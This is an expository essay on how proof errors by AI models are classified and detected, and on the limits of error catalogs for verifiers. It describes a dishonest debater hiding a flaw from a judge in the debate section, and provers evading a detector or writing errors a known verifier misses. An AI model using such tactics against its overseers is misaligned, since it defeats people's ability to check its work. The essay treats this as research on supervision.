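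A flawed strategy and a wrong step are thus often the same failure described in two ways, and the experts sometimes saw the flawed strategy first. On question 2, Paul Nelson saw that the best attempt's strategy could not succeed, then looked for the first place where the model claimed more than is generally true. He found a "standard" existence result that never holds. A verifier could work in the same order, but only if it knew enough about the subject to see that the strategy could not work.

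In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a more formal test, run in June with ten new problems. Expert referees graded 39 solutions from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on public models. Seven problems had at least one solution that passed. The referees repeatedly saw solutions that worked through routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". The share of sound steps is therefore a poor measure of a proof, since a solution with 38 sound routine steps and two unjustified crucial ones would score 95%.

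The referees rated errors by how hard they were to repair instead of by type. A gap was minor if the referee trusted another expert to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix. A solution needed major revisions if its strategy would take significant further work to carry out, and the referees rejected it if the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Results from a third batch came out in October. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). The problems and the scoring had changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate. Still, the February comments show what kinds of error occur in research mathematics better than they show how often current systems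 make them.

### A taxonomy from the post-mortems

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the February comments into four failure modes:

- **Citation fabrication:** inventing a paper, lemma or attribution.
- **Premise smuggling:** asserting a substantial claim as background knowledge, without proof or citation.
- **Silent reformulation:** solving an easier problem and presenting it as the original.
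- **Compatibility gap:** getting each local step right without showing that the steps are consistent with one another.

The first two errors usually occur in a particular sentence, while the last two involve the whole argument. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built tools only for the first two. They generated eight proofs for three of the ten questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in *First Proof*, and all eight were wrong. A manual audit found a smuggled premise in every proof but no confirmed fabricated citations.

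Their detector for smuggled premises searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then uses a model to judge whether each matching sentence makes an important unsupported claim. It caught four of the eight proofs. The model confirmed five sentences, all of them real cases, but the detector missed proofs that quietly applied a real theorem or formula where it doesn't hold. A prover trained against this detector could probably evade it by leaving out the phrases.

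Eight proofs on three questions are too few to estimate how common each mode is. The boundary between the modes is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee present question 8 as a case where the local steps are not wrong and only the global argument is missing, but Abouzaid traced the failure in each answer to a named step.

### How the mix of errors changes with a stronger prover

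*AdvancedMathBench* has enough proofs to compare a strong prover with a weaker one. GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2-Preview-35B attempted the same 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams or similar sources. The table groups by type both their failures and the wrong proofs each model accepted when verifying a separate set of 888 proofs.

| Error type | GPT-5.5's failed proofs | Intern-S2's failed proofs | Wrong proofs GPT-5.5 accepted | Wrong proofs Intern-S2 accepted |
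|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 41 (43.6%) | 48 (27.1%) | 11 (9.8%) | 34 (13.5%) |
| Assumption | 12 (12.8%) | 17 (9.6%) | 1 (0.9%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Reasoning | 26 (27.7%) | 81 (45.8%) | 74 (66.1%) | 152 (60.6%) |
| Structure | 2 (2.1%) | 18 (10.2%) | 25 (22.3%) | 59 (23.5%) |
| Other | 13 (13.8%) | 13 (7.3%) | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| **Total** | **94** | **177** | **112** | **251** |

Strategy errors make up a much larger share of failures for GPT-5.5, the stronger prover, than for Intern-S2, and reasoning errors make up a much smaller share. Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce with this many failures. The shares seem to differ because GPT-5.5 made about a third as many reasoning errors as Intern-S2 but nearly as many strategy errors. GPT-5.5's larger share of "other" errors is based on 13 failures for each model and could be due to chance.

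Only some strategy errors are whole-argument errors. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 41 cases, the model misjudged what it should prove, for example by declaring a true statement false and constructing a "counterexample", which must contain a bad step. The other 14 cases are misread problems, where the proof may be flawless but answers a different question. In one example from the benchmark, a model replaced the condition |*x*| > *M* with *x* > *M* and so left out what happens as *x* tends to −∞. GPT-5.5, the stronger prover, did no better on this type than Intern-S2, which misread 12 problems.

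The table may also overstate the share of strategy errors, because an automatic verifier determined which proofs counted as failures. On held-out proofs, it rejected 85.0% of the wrong ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. The share would be overstated if the verifier misses subtle reasoning errors more often than misread problems. This bias could be worse for GPT-5.5, whose reasoning errors are presumably harder to spot.

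The two right-hand columns cover only the wrong proofs that the verifiers accepted, and the paper does not give the total number of errors of each type, so readers cannot calculate miss rates by type from the table. All 11 of the strategy errors that GPT-5.5 accepted were misread problems. Suppose the 888 proofs included 300 with reasoning errors and 12 with misread problems. GPT-5.5 would then have missed 25% of the reasoning errors and 92% of the misread problems. Across all types, GPT-5.5 missed 26.7% of the wrong proofs and Intern-S2 missed 61.3%.

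The selection of proofs also affects the mix of errors. The researchers removed proofs that Intern-S2 judged the same way every time and kept plausible ones on which its verdict varied. A proof that openly argued for the opposite of the required statement would seldom pass this filter, which may be why the two verifiers accepted only one such proof between them.

Over-strict marking caused nearly all of GPT-5.5's wrongful rejections and 12 of Intern-S2's 17. In the other five, Intern-S2 accepted only one reading of a definition. For example, it rejected a valid proof that generated a family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both generate the same family. A verifier that looks for changed problems has to recognize when two different statements are equivalent.

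### Missing ideas and proofs that look complete

Combinatorics problems often depend on one idea, such as a quantity that stays the same through every move of a game. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, with four attempts per model at each problem, and sorted the proofs that fell short of full marks by their main fault. The main fault was a missing core mechanism in 41.2% of these proofs and a wrong mathematical target in 20.0%, while it was a false lemma in 9.8% and incomplete case analysis in 3.9%.

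These shares don't rise with the strength of the prover. The core mechanism was missing in 85 of GPT-5.5's 174 failures and 180 of the weakest model's 363, about half in each case. Wrong targets made up 18% of GPT-5.5's failures and 21% of the weakest model's. This suggests that the shift toward strategy errors in *AdvancedMathBench* isn't a general law, though the two results don't contradict each other, since the problems and error types differ. A model graded the proofs, and people who audited 50 of its scores accepted 45, called four debatable and rejected one.

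A missing idea is hard for a grader to notice when the rest of the proof looks right. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofGrader, which scores proofs from 0 to 7 using a reference solution and a marking scheme. They inspected 50 cases in which it disagreed substantially with human experts. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, even when their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors, such as a broken reduction to a simpler problem, as minor gaps in justification.

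ProofGrader gave too little credit about as often as it gave too much, for example by counting one flaw twice or penalizing an early slip in an otherwise correct proof. Making it stricter on every proof would fix some grading mistakes and create others.

The information given to the grader about the problem makes a large difference. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the same underlying model overscored weak proofs (rated 0 to 2 by experts) by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that a grader without this material has trouble judging how much progress a proof has made. A marking scheme effectively specifies which idea the grader should look for.

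### Adding whole-argument types to a catalog

A catalog can include "proves the wrong statement", "parts don't fit together" and "missing central idea". How much these entries help depends on whether a verifier can test for them.

Of these errors, proving the wrong statement is the easiest to test for. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving research-level results and reports that models sometimes change a quantifier, restrict the domain or prove only a special case. QED's verifier therefore compares the proof's statement with the original word by word. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* adds a similar check to its test on 16 proofs from the second First Proof batch. Such a check would catch an openly altered statement, but could easily pass the coloring argument, because its last line resembles the problem statement. A verifier has to notice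 that the prover chose the colors separately for each pair to reject that argument.

Asking for a concrete object can reveal that the parts of a proof don't fit together. The coloring argument fails at once if the prover has to write down a single color for each corner. Zhang and colleagues asked for such objects in half of their problems and checked them with programs. In one case, GPT-5.5 earned 6 of 7 points for a proof that needed a set of cells with special properties. The proof attributed the set to a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" but never specified the pattern in full, and the object GPT-5.5 submitted failed the check. The method works for colorings, tilings and similar objects, but a proof that something is impossible has no object to submit.

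Testing for a missing central idea requires far more knowledge. The verifier has to know what the idea is or, as with questions 4 and 7 of *First Proof*, know why any proof without it must fail. A marking scheme can supply this knowledge for a contest problem, but nobody has one for an open problem. "Missing central idea" is therefore a verdict, like "does not follow". Adding it to a catalog improves coverage but doesn't give the verifier a way to detect the error.

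On 31 qualifying-exam problems in *AdvancedMathBench*, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so the first correlation may partly reflect strictness rather than skill at spotting errors.

QED requires the prover to mark its key original steps, and the verifier enforces this, which makes it harder to hide a gap among routine details. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. This is encouraging evidence of soundness on research problems, since most of the 197 rejected candidates were presumably wrong and no wrong one got through. But QED also checks citations and logic in separate stages, so the result doesn't show how much the marked steps contributed.

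Human labels for these broad types are likely to be noisy too. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored proofs of research-level problems and marked features such as logical errors and conceptual misunderstandings. When several people graded the same answer, they agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time but less consistently on which features to mark.

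### Flaws that nobody can find

In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. An opponent is meant to defeat a false argument by pointing to one bad step, which the judge then checks. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, in what is called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false.

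For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number *N* is prime, splits the possible divisors into a vast number of ranges, and claims that no range contains a divisor of *N*. If *N* is the product of two large primes, only the claim about the range containing the smaller prime is false. The opponent can know that *N* isn't prime without knowing which range that is. If an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, which proves that 91 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. The same test is fast for a 600-digit number, but finding the factors is not.

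Here the opponent can win by explaining the remainder test, if the judge can follow it. Cases are harder when the judge can't understand the opponent's reason for doubt. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments. Rejecting all such arguments would also mean rejecting correct ones of the same size, because nobody can find a flaw in those either.

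Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with moderate computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. The debater must have an honest argument that it can lay out in steps the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate the probability that each part of the argument is true, so the opponent no longer needs to find the false part.

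The guarantee in the second paper holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The argument about *N* doesn't qualify. With a million equally likely ranges, each claim has a 99.9999% chance of being true, yet the conclusion is certainly false. To prove a true claim, an honest prover would have to find a more stable argument, and there may not always be one.

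First Proof's third batch dealt with the effort of checking more simply, through its scoring. A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank one or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. One system, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank. This scoring encourages provers to withhold doubtful arguments, but it can penalize a wrong proof only if a referee recognizes that it is wrong.

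## Measuring how much a catalog covers

A list of faults in single steps leaves out whole-argument errors, but a tester can know that a catalog has gaps without knowing how large they are. Nobody can count every error a prover might make, so testers must estimate coverage from a sample. They can look at the size of the residual category, how often new types appear as they read more errors, or how many types have appeared exactly once.

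### The residual share

The simplest estimate of what a catalog misses is the share of errors that annotators label "other". In *AdvancedMathBench*, 13 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs got that label, so the named types cover about 86% of its failures. With so few proofs, the true "other" share could plausibly be from 8% to 22%.

If every error in a sample of *n* fits the catalog, the estimated share of uncatalogued errors is zero, but the true share may be higher. If the true share is *p*, the chance of seeing no uncatalogued errors among *n* independent errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who reads 300 errors and can match all of them to catalog entries may therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of errors from that source are uncatalogued.

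The bound holds only if the tester fixed the catalog before reading the sample. A tester who adds a new type for every error that doesn't fit will always end with no unclassified errors, even in a sample of three.

The residual share also depends on who does the labeling, because an annotator who dislikes "other" will stretch a named type to avoid it. A large residual category may also contain a simple pattern. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. The pupil answered 923 + 481 with 114. Whenever a column produced a carry, he wrote down the carried 1 and forgot the units digit, so 2 + 8 gave 1 and 9 + 4 gave 1. Adding one type for this mistake would have moved nearly all of his errors out of "other".

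### New types and types seen once

A tester who builds a catalog while reading errors can track how fast it grows. Suppose the first 100 errors contain nine types, the next 100 add two, and the next 100 add one. The catalog is approaching saturation, and the last batch suggests that about 1% of further errors will be of a new type. But this estimate uses only the last 100 errors, and reading the same errors in a different order could change it.

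The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the whole sample. If *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that occur exactly once among *n* errors, then

$$\Pr(\text{the next error is of an unseen type})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

This is because an error's type is absent from the rest of the sample only if that error is the sole example of its type. So if the tester had read a randomly chosen error last, its type would have been new with probability *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. With 300 errors in 12 types, three of which occur once, the estimate is 1%. The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing, since that 1% could be one type or fifty very rare ones.

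Merging rare error types before computing the estimate can make it misleadingly low. Suppose 90 of 100 errors fall under five common types and the other ten are each of a different type. The Good–Turing estimate is then a 10% chance that the next error will be of a new type. If the tester first merges those ten types into "miscellaneous algebra errors", no type occurs only once and the estimate falls to zero. The merged type may well cover the next unusual error too, but only because it is a catch-all.

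### A catalog frozen at 56 types

Wang and colleagues also used *Reasoning Jury*, their system in which several models judge a solution together, to build a catalog. They collected solutions to the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME from three models, and a jury of four other models listed the defects. A language model then read the defects in batches, keeping every existing type and adding a new one only when a defect fitted none of them. It then merged near-duplicates and froze the list at 56 types, including four "other" types for particular subjects.

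They then applied the frozen list to a fourth model, nemotron-3-super, which had attempted each problem 64 times. The jury found 3,384 defects, which fall under 54 of the 56 types. The estimates look excellent:

| Measure | Count | Estimated uncatalogued share |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in "other" types | 35 | 1.0% |
| Types that occur exactly once | 0 | 0% |
| Defects with no type at all | 0 | At most about 0.09% |

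The two empty types are both "other" types, and the rarest of the remaining 54 occur twice. A list built from three models seems to cover almost all of a fourth model's errors.

Much of this follows from how the list was made, though. The merging step removed types that might have occurred only once. The labeling step retried any defect without a type until it had one, so the result in the last row of the table was nearly guaranteed. A strange defect would have ended up under whichever type seemed closest.

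Some types are also so broad that nearly any error would fit them. "Incorrect claim about a mathematical fact" contains 218 defects. The largest type, "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise", contains 927, or 27% of the total. It describes what the model did after making an error, so the false premise could be of any kind, including one that nobody has listed.

Repeated attempts at the same problem can also distort the estimate. If one problem leads to an unusual error, that error may appear in dozens of the 64 attempts, so its type won't count as occurring only once. The Good–Turing estimate treats the 3,384 defects as independent draws, but for predicting errors on new problems, the sample size is closer to 30. A fairer estimate would leave out one problem at a time and count the types that occur on no other problem.

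All three estimates also leave out errors that the jury missed. On Hard2Verify, a jury of the same four models plus nemotron caught 75% of the wrong steps. If the jury here also caught 75% of the errors, and every error it missed was uncatalogued, coverage would be about 74% instead of 99%. It is extreme to assume that every missed error was uncatalogued, but unfamiliar kinds of errors are presumably easier to miss, so actual coverage is probably between those two figures.

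Wang and colleagues present the catalog as a demonstration and warn that another run could produce different types and counts. To measure coverage, they would need to let the labeling model answer "fits no type," accept that answer as final, and count the rare types before merging them.

### Types found by clustering

A different approach starts without a list of error types. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 304,865 wrong solutions that 15 models produced for problems ranging from elementary to college level. They gave GPT-4o each problem, its correct answer and the wrong solution, and had it write short, general descriptions of the errors. A second model turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had vectors close together. A standard algorithm, k-means,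 then sorted the vectors into 39 clusters, each of which became an error type.

The fixed list used for comparison has nine types: errors of calculation, counting, unit conversion, values taken from the problem, invented information, choice of operator, choice of formula, missing steps, and contradictions. Several of the clusters have no obvious place on this list, including failing to consider all possible solutions, neglecting boundary conditions, and treating overlapping events as independent. An annotator using the list might label a failure to consider all possible solutions as a missing step, which would hide that the solution left out a case.

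GPT-4o's labels were accurate 83.3% of the time under the clustering framework and 35.7% of the time with the fixed list of nine error types. Part of this gap may arise because the framework gives GPT-4o the correct answer and the fixed-list prompt does not. Even so, 35.7% is low enough to cast doubt on any share of errors that GPT-4o might report as falling outside the nine types.

Clustering doesn't measure coverage, because k-means puts every description in the nearest cluster, however poor the fit, so the residual share is always zero. The number of types also depends on the method. Sun and colleagues got 38 clusters with a close relative of k-means, and 28 and 26 with two other algorithms. Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025) clustered the errors of four models on competition problems in *Can LLMs understand Math?* and found only seven types, including "partial misunderstanding" and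 "calculation error".

Dividing the same errors more finely produces more types that occur only once, which raises the Good–Turing estimate. But having many clusters doesn't guarantee a fine division. "Misunderstanding of problem requirements" and "misinterpretation of what the problem is asking for" are separate clusters among the 39, and it is hard to see how a verifier would check for one and not the other. Clustering seems most useful for suggesting types that a person can then define properly.

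### Bugs in children's subtraction

Researchers faced the same questions with schoolchildren in the 1970s. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of "bugs", faulty procedures that a pupil follows consistently. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger will answer 52 − 38 with 26. A bug has to reproduce every digit of a pupil's answers on a whole test, so it is a far more precise error type than "calculation slip".

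Two computer programs, BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY, compared pupils' answers with the known bugs. The researchers examined unexplained errors by hand and added any new bugs they found. After several thousand tests, the list contained 89 observed subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn (1980) described it in *Repair Theory* as "converging" because few new bugs were turning up. They still did not treat it as complete, partly because they had learned the most from some of the rarest bugs.

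The list left many pupils unexplained. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analyzed. The figure covers several programs and counts children rather than errors, so it isn't a direct measure of the list's coverage. But it shows that a nearly saturated catalog can still leave a great deal out.

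These findings are compatible because the search only added errors that followed a consistent procedure. Pupils who make careless slips fit no bug, and neither do pupils who switch from one faulty procedure to another during a test, which Brown and VanLehn call "tinkering". Testing more of these pupils would not add to the list of bugs. Similarly, a saturation curve for a catalog of wrong steps would be just as flat if half of a prover's failures were whole-argument errors.

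Brown and VanLehn called the catalog an "extensional, ad hoc theory of bugs", meaning that it explained errors by listing them. With repair theory, they tried to generate the list from a few principles. They wrote a standard method of subtraction as twelve rules and deleted one rule at a time. A pupil who follows the remaining rules may reach an impasse, a step the pupil can't carry out, and will then improvise a repair.

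Suppose the missing rule is the one that tells the pupil to borrow when the top digit is too small. In 52 − 38, the pupil has to take 8 from 2 and gets stuck. Different repairs lead to different bugs:

| Repair | What the pupil does | Answer to 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves the units column blank | 2 in the tens column only |
| Quit | Gives up on the problem | None |
| Swap | Takes 2 from 8 | 26 |
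| Go back to counting | Takes 8 objects from 2 and has none left | 20 |

Researchers had observed all four. The same repairs apply to other impasses, so short lists of deletions and repairs can combine into many bugs. The theory also has filters that reject implausible repairs, such as leaving a blank in the middle of an answer. However, the filter against such blanks wrongly removes the first bug in the table, which real pupils do have.

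The theory generated 33 procedures. By December 1979, 21 of them were known bugs and ten were bugs that nobody had seen. Of the other two, one was correct and the other was too absurd to expect from a pupil. Brown and VanLehn report that six of the predicted bugs had turned up in the three months since they first tested the theory. Predicting specific bugs before anyone has seen them is impressive, and statistical estimates can't do it. Good–Turing can suggest that 1% of errors are of unseen types, but a tester has to know what an error is to plant it in a proof.

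However, the theory produced only 21 of the 89 known bugs, or 24%. Brown and VanLehn could raise this to 43 bugs by adding nine more conditions under which pupils get stuck. They left these conditions out because they had chosen them to fit the data, and a theory that one can adjust to produce any bug predicts very little.

A similar method might work for proofs. Deleting "check the hypotheses" from a procedure for applying theorems would generate a misapplication of every theorem in a textbook, including theorems that no prover in the sample had misused. This would be harder than it was for subtraction, because proving theorems can't be reduced to twelve rules.

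### Errors from a different source

All of these statistical estimates assume that future errors will come from the same source as the sample. This may not hold even for a single pupil. Brown and VanLehn had anecdotal evidence that some pupils showed one bug on one test and a different bug a few days later. The second bug was usually another repair of the same impasse.

Changing the prover can distort a coverage estimate far more, as the counts from Sun and colleagues show. Suppose a tester had built a catalog only from the errors of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The tables record 127,696 errors for this model, in 29 of the 39 clusters. The smallest of those 29 clusters has 738 errors, so no type occurs only once and the Good–Turing estimate of the uncatalogued share is zero. If the tester had fixed the 29 types in advance, the 3/*n* bound would put that share at no more than about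 0.002%.

OpenAI's stronger o1-mini made far fewer errors on the same problems (35,201), but 38% of them are in clusters where the tables record none for Llama. These clusters include neglected boundary conditions (6.6% of o1-mini's errors), overlapping events treated as independent (5.9%) and misused trigonometric functions (5.8%). The catalog's coverage would fall from 100% to 62%.

Llama's exact zeros are a little suspicious because no count in the tables lies between 0 and 209, which suggests that the researchers dropped small counts. But even if each of Llama's ten empty clusters actually had 208 errors, these would make up only 1.6% of its total. The overlap between clusters is a more serious caveat, because a tester might have filed some of o1-mini's boundary errors under "insufficient understanding of problem constraints", which Llama's catalog does include. Coverage would then fall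 by less, though a verifier trained on Llama's examples of that type might not recognize o1-mini's boundary errors.

Training a prover against the verifier also changes the source. In the earlier example of selection, each round multiplied the ratio of uncatalogued to named errors by 18. Suppose a tester reads 3,000 wrong proofs, finds no uncatalogued errors and concludes that their share is at most 0.1%. If the share is exactly 0.1%, it rises to 1.8% after one round, 24% after two and 85% after three. To be confident that the share would stay below 1% for three rounds, the tester would have to read about 1.7 million wrong proofs at the start and find no uncatalogued errors. Drawing a new sample after each round would take much less work.

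## The argument that no finite catalog covers every error

Several logicians have argued that no finite catalog can cover every reasoning error, even if testers add a type for each uncatalogued error they find. Some of their reasons are weak, but one version of the argument is a theorem, which applies only to catalogs that meet its premises.

### Infinitely many errors

In 1847 Augustus De Morgan doubted that anyone could ever classify "the ways in which men may arrive at an error" (quoted by Schmidt). His doubt is partly about causes, such as haste or prejudice, which a verifier can't see. H. W. B. Joseph made a broader claim in 1906: "Truth may have its norms, but error is infinite in its aberrations". The philosopher Aloysius Martinich gave a reason for this in 1984, arguing that correct reasoning rests on a few principles but the number of incorrect patterns has no limit (excerpted as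 *Aloysius Martinich on Informal Logical Fallacies*).

A short list can cover infinitely many errors. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has infinitely many wrong answers, and the test "Is it different from 4?" catches them all. Even Joseph used Aristotle's list of fallacies. Powers takes the opposite view to Joseph's in *The One Fallacy Theory*, arguing that equivocation is the only fallacy. A catalog with that single entry would cover every fallacy in Powers's sense, but it would omit "5 × 6 = 10", which doesn't depend on ambiguity.

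A convincing case against finite catalogs has to show that no set of usable tests could pick out all the wrong arguments, and counting the errors isn't enough to show this.

### Massey's asymmetry

In papers from 1975 and 1981, Gerald Massey argued that logic has a theory of validity but none of invalidity. A logician can show that an argument is valid by correctly translating it into a valid form of some logical system. But correctly translating it into an invalid form doesn't show that it is invalid, because another correct translation might have a valid form, perhaps in a system that nobody has invented yet.

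One of Massey's examples is "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk". Written as "*p*, so *q*", it has an invalid form. Donald Davidson later found a valid form by translating it in terms of events, as "some event was a walk by John and was by the river, so some event was a walk by John". A logician who had rejected the argument because of its first form would have been wrong.

Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, traces the idea to a 1967 paper by James Oliver, which contains an even simpler case. Suppose that if something is red, then everything is red, and suppose that everything is red. It follows that something is red. This argument has the form of affirming the consequent, a standard fallacy, but it is valid because the second premise alone is enough for the conclusion.

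Massey allowed one exception, an argument with true premises and a false conclusion, which is invalid however one translates it. In all other cases, Massey concluded, verdicts of invalidity rest on intuition, and so do accusations of fallacy.

Govier, in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, objects to two steps in this reasoning. Some fallacies, such as arguments that beg the question, are valid, so a theory of fallacies needn't be a theory of invalidity. The lack of a purely formal method also doesn't rule out an adequate one, because people who understand an argument can often judge which translation captures it.

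Botting (2014), in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, replies that redefining "fallacy" doesn't help as long as some arguments are fallacious because they are invalid. He adds that argumentation schemes have the same weakness as formal translations. A bad use of one scheme might be a good use of another that nobody has described, so the critic would have to know that the list of schemes is complete. Botting proposes lowering the standard of proof and treating an invalid translation as evidence that the argument is invalid. This evidence is strong when it is hard to see what other form the argument could have, as in "Roses are red, so Einstein was a genius", and weak when the translation leaves out much of the argument's structure.

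Krabbe gives a more direct reply in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*. Massey used this argument: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh isn't; Pittsburgh isn't; so Harrisburg is. The premises and conclusion are all true, so Massey's exception doesn't apply. But if Philadelphia were the capital, the premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false. That counterexample shows, without any search through translations, that the argument is invalid.

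Krabbe's reply seems right, and it limits what Massey's argument can establish. Critics can expose many invalid arguments one at a time. But Massey's examples do show that it is risky to reject an argument because it fits a pattern such as affirming the consequent, since valid arguments can fit that pattern too.

Exceptions are hard to list as well. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, argues that some forms, such as "Most *x*s are *y*s, so this *x* is a *y*", do make their ordinary instances invalid. Instances with contradictory premises or logically true conclusions are valid, so Bowles sets them aside. But he also gives another kind of exception, the argument that most swans have a color that they share with most swans and with this swan, so this swan has such a color. This argument is valid because its premise guarantees its conclusion.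 Bowles doesn't know how many other kinds of exception there are.

### A version with a proof

First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if", applied to objects and relations such as "less than". With suitable axioms about sets, it is enough to express nearly all of mathematics. An inference in this logic is invalid if there is a situation, however artificial, in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. The argument against finite catalogs then has four steps:

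1. A catalog is a finite set of tests, and whenever a test applies to an inference, a program can confirm this. (When the test doesn't apply, the program may run forever.)
2. No test flags a valid inference.
3. No program can list all the invalid inferences of first-order logic.
4. Therefore, every such catalog misses some invalid inference.

A single test can cover infinitely many errors. One such test is whether an argument fails in some finite situation. For example, "Everyone admires someone, so someone is admired by everyone" fails for two people who each admire only themselves, so it is invalid. A program can search for such counterexamples by checking every situation with one object, then two, then three, and so on. The test therefore satisfies the first two premises.

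Tests that use only finite situations still miss some errors. Suppose that everything is less than something, and that whenever *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*, *a* is less than *c*. In any finite situation, it follows that something is less than itself, because a chain of larger and larger objects must eventually return to an earlier one. But the premises are also true of the whole numbers, and no whole number is less than itself, so the argument is invalid. A tester could add a test for arguments about order that fail for the whole numbers, but by step 4, no finite number of additions will catch every error.

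Step 3 combines two results. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, from 1929, shows that every valid first-order inference has a finite proof in a fixed system of rules. A program can therefore list the valid inferences by generating all possible proofs in order. If a second program could list the invalid ones, anyone could decide whether a given inference is valid by running both programs until it appeared on one of the lists. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every inference, so the second program can't exist.

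Turing's proof links validity to whether a computer program ever stops. For any program, one can write premises that describe its starting state and instructions, and a conclusion that it eventually stops. The inference is valid exactly when the program stops, because tracing a run that stops gives a proof of the conclusion, while a run that goes on forever is a counterexample.

No general method can predict whether programs stop. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

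A program can run all of the catalog's tests side by side and list every inference that any of them flags. By premise 2, this list contains only invalid inferences, and by premise 3, it can't contain all of them. This reasoning applies to any finite number of tests, and to an infinite catalog if a program generates its tests.

One can even construct an inference that a given catalog misses. The construction uses a program *D* that runs the catalog's tests on an inference whose conclusion is "*D* stops". *D* stops exactly when some test flags this inference. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.) If a test flagged the inference, *D* would stop, so the test would have flagged a valid inference, which premise 2 rules out. So no test flags it, *D* runs forever, and the inference is invalid. A prover who knows the tests can therefore write an error that they miss. Adding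 this error to the catalog creates a new catalog, and the same construction gives a new program and an inference about it that the new catalog misses.

### Relaxing the premises

A catalog can cover every error if it may also flag valid inferences, which premise 2 forbids. In the extreme case, its only test flags everything, so the verifier rejects every proof. Less extreme catalogs also flag valid inferences. A textbook by Karl Lambert and William Ulrich analyzes an attack on a speaker's character as the invalid form "*A*, *B*, so not *C*". Govier notes that this form also fits a valid argument: the table is brown, nothing brown is green, so the table isn't green. Many real catalogs break premise 2 as well, for instance by counting a valid but briefly justified step as an error. The theorem doesn't apply to them, but any extra coverage they gain this way reduces completeness.

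The residual entry "does not follow" satisfies premise 2 but not premise 1. It covers every invalid inference and no valid one, but no program can confirm it in every case where it applies. It gives the verifier no pattern to look for, so the verifier must still work out whether the inference is valid. Krabbe prefers this label, in its Latin form *non sequitur*, as the general name for objectionable invalidity, but puts the burden of proof on the critic. A verifier could follow the same rule and reject a step as a non sequitur only when it can produce a counterexample that a program can check. The entry would then be usable, but by the theorem it would no longer cover every invalid inference.

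Premise 3 fails for simpler logics. Propositional logic deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if" between whole statements, and a truth table settles any inference in it. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a method for deriving invalid forms from other invalid forms, much as ordinary logic derives theorems from axioms. In propositional logic, it starts by rejecting the bare statement *p*, since an arbitrary statement isn't a law of logic. It then has two rules:

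- Reject any formula that implies a rejected formula.
- Reject any formula that has a rejected special case.

Affirming the consequent corresponds to the formula

$$((p\to q)\land q)\to p.$$

Putting *p* → *p* in place of *q* gives the special case

$$((p\to(p\to p))\land(p\to p))\to p.$$

Everything before the last arrow is always true, so this formula implies *p*, and the first rule rejects it. The second rule then rejects the original formula.

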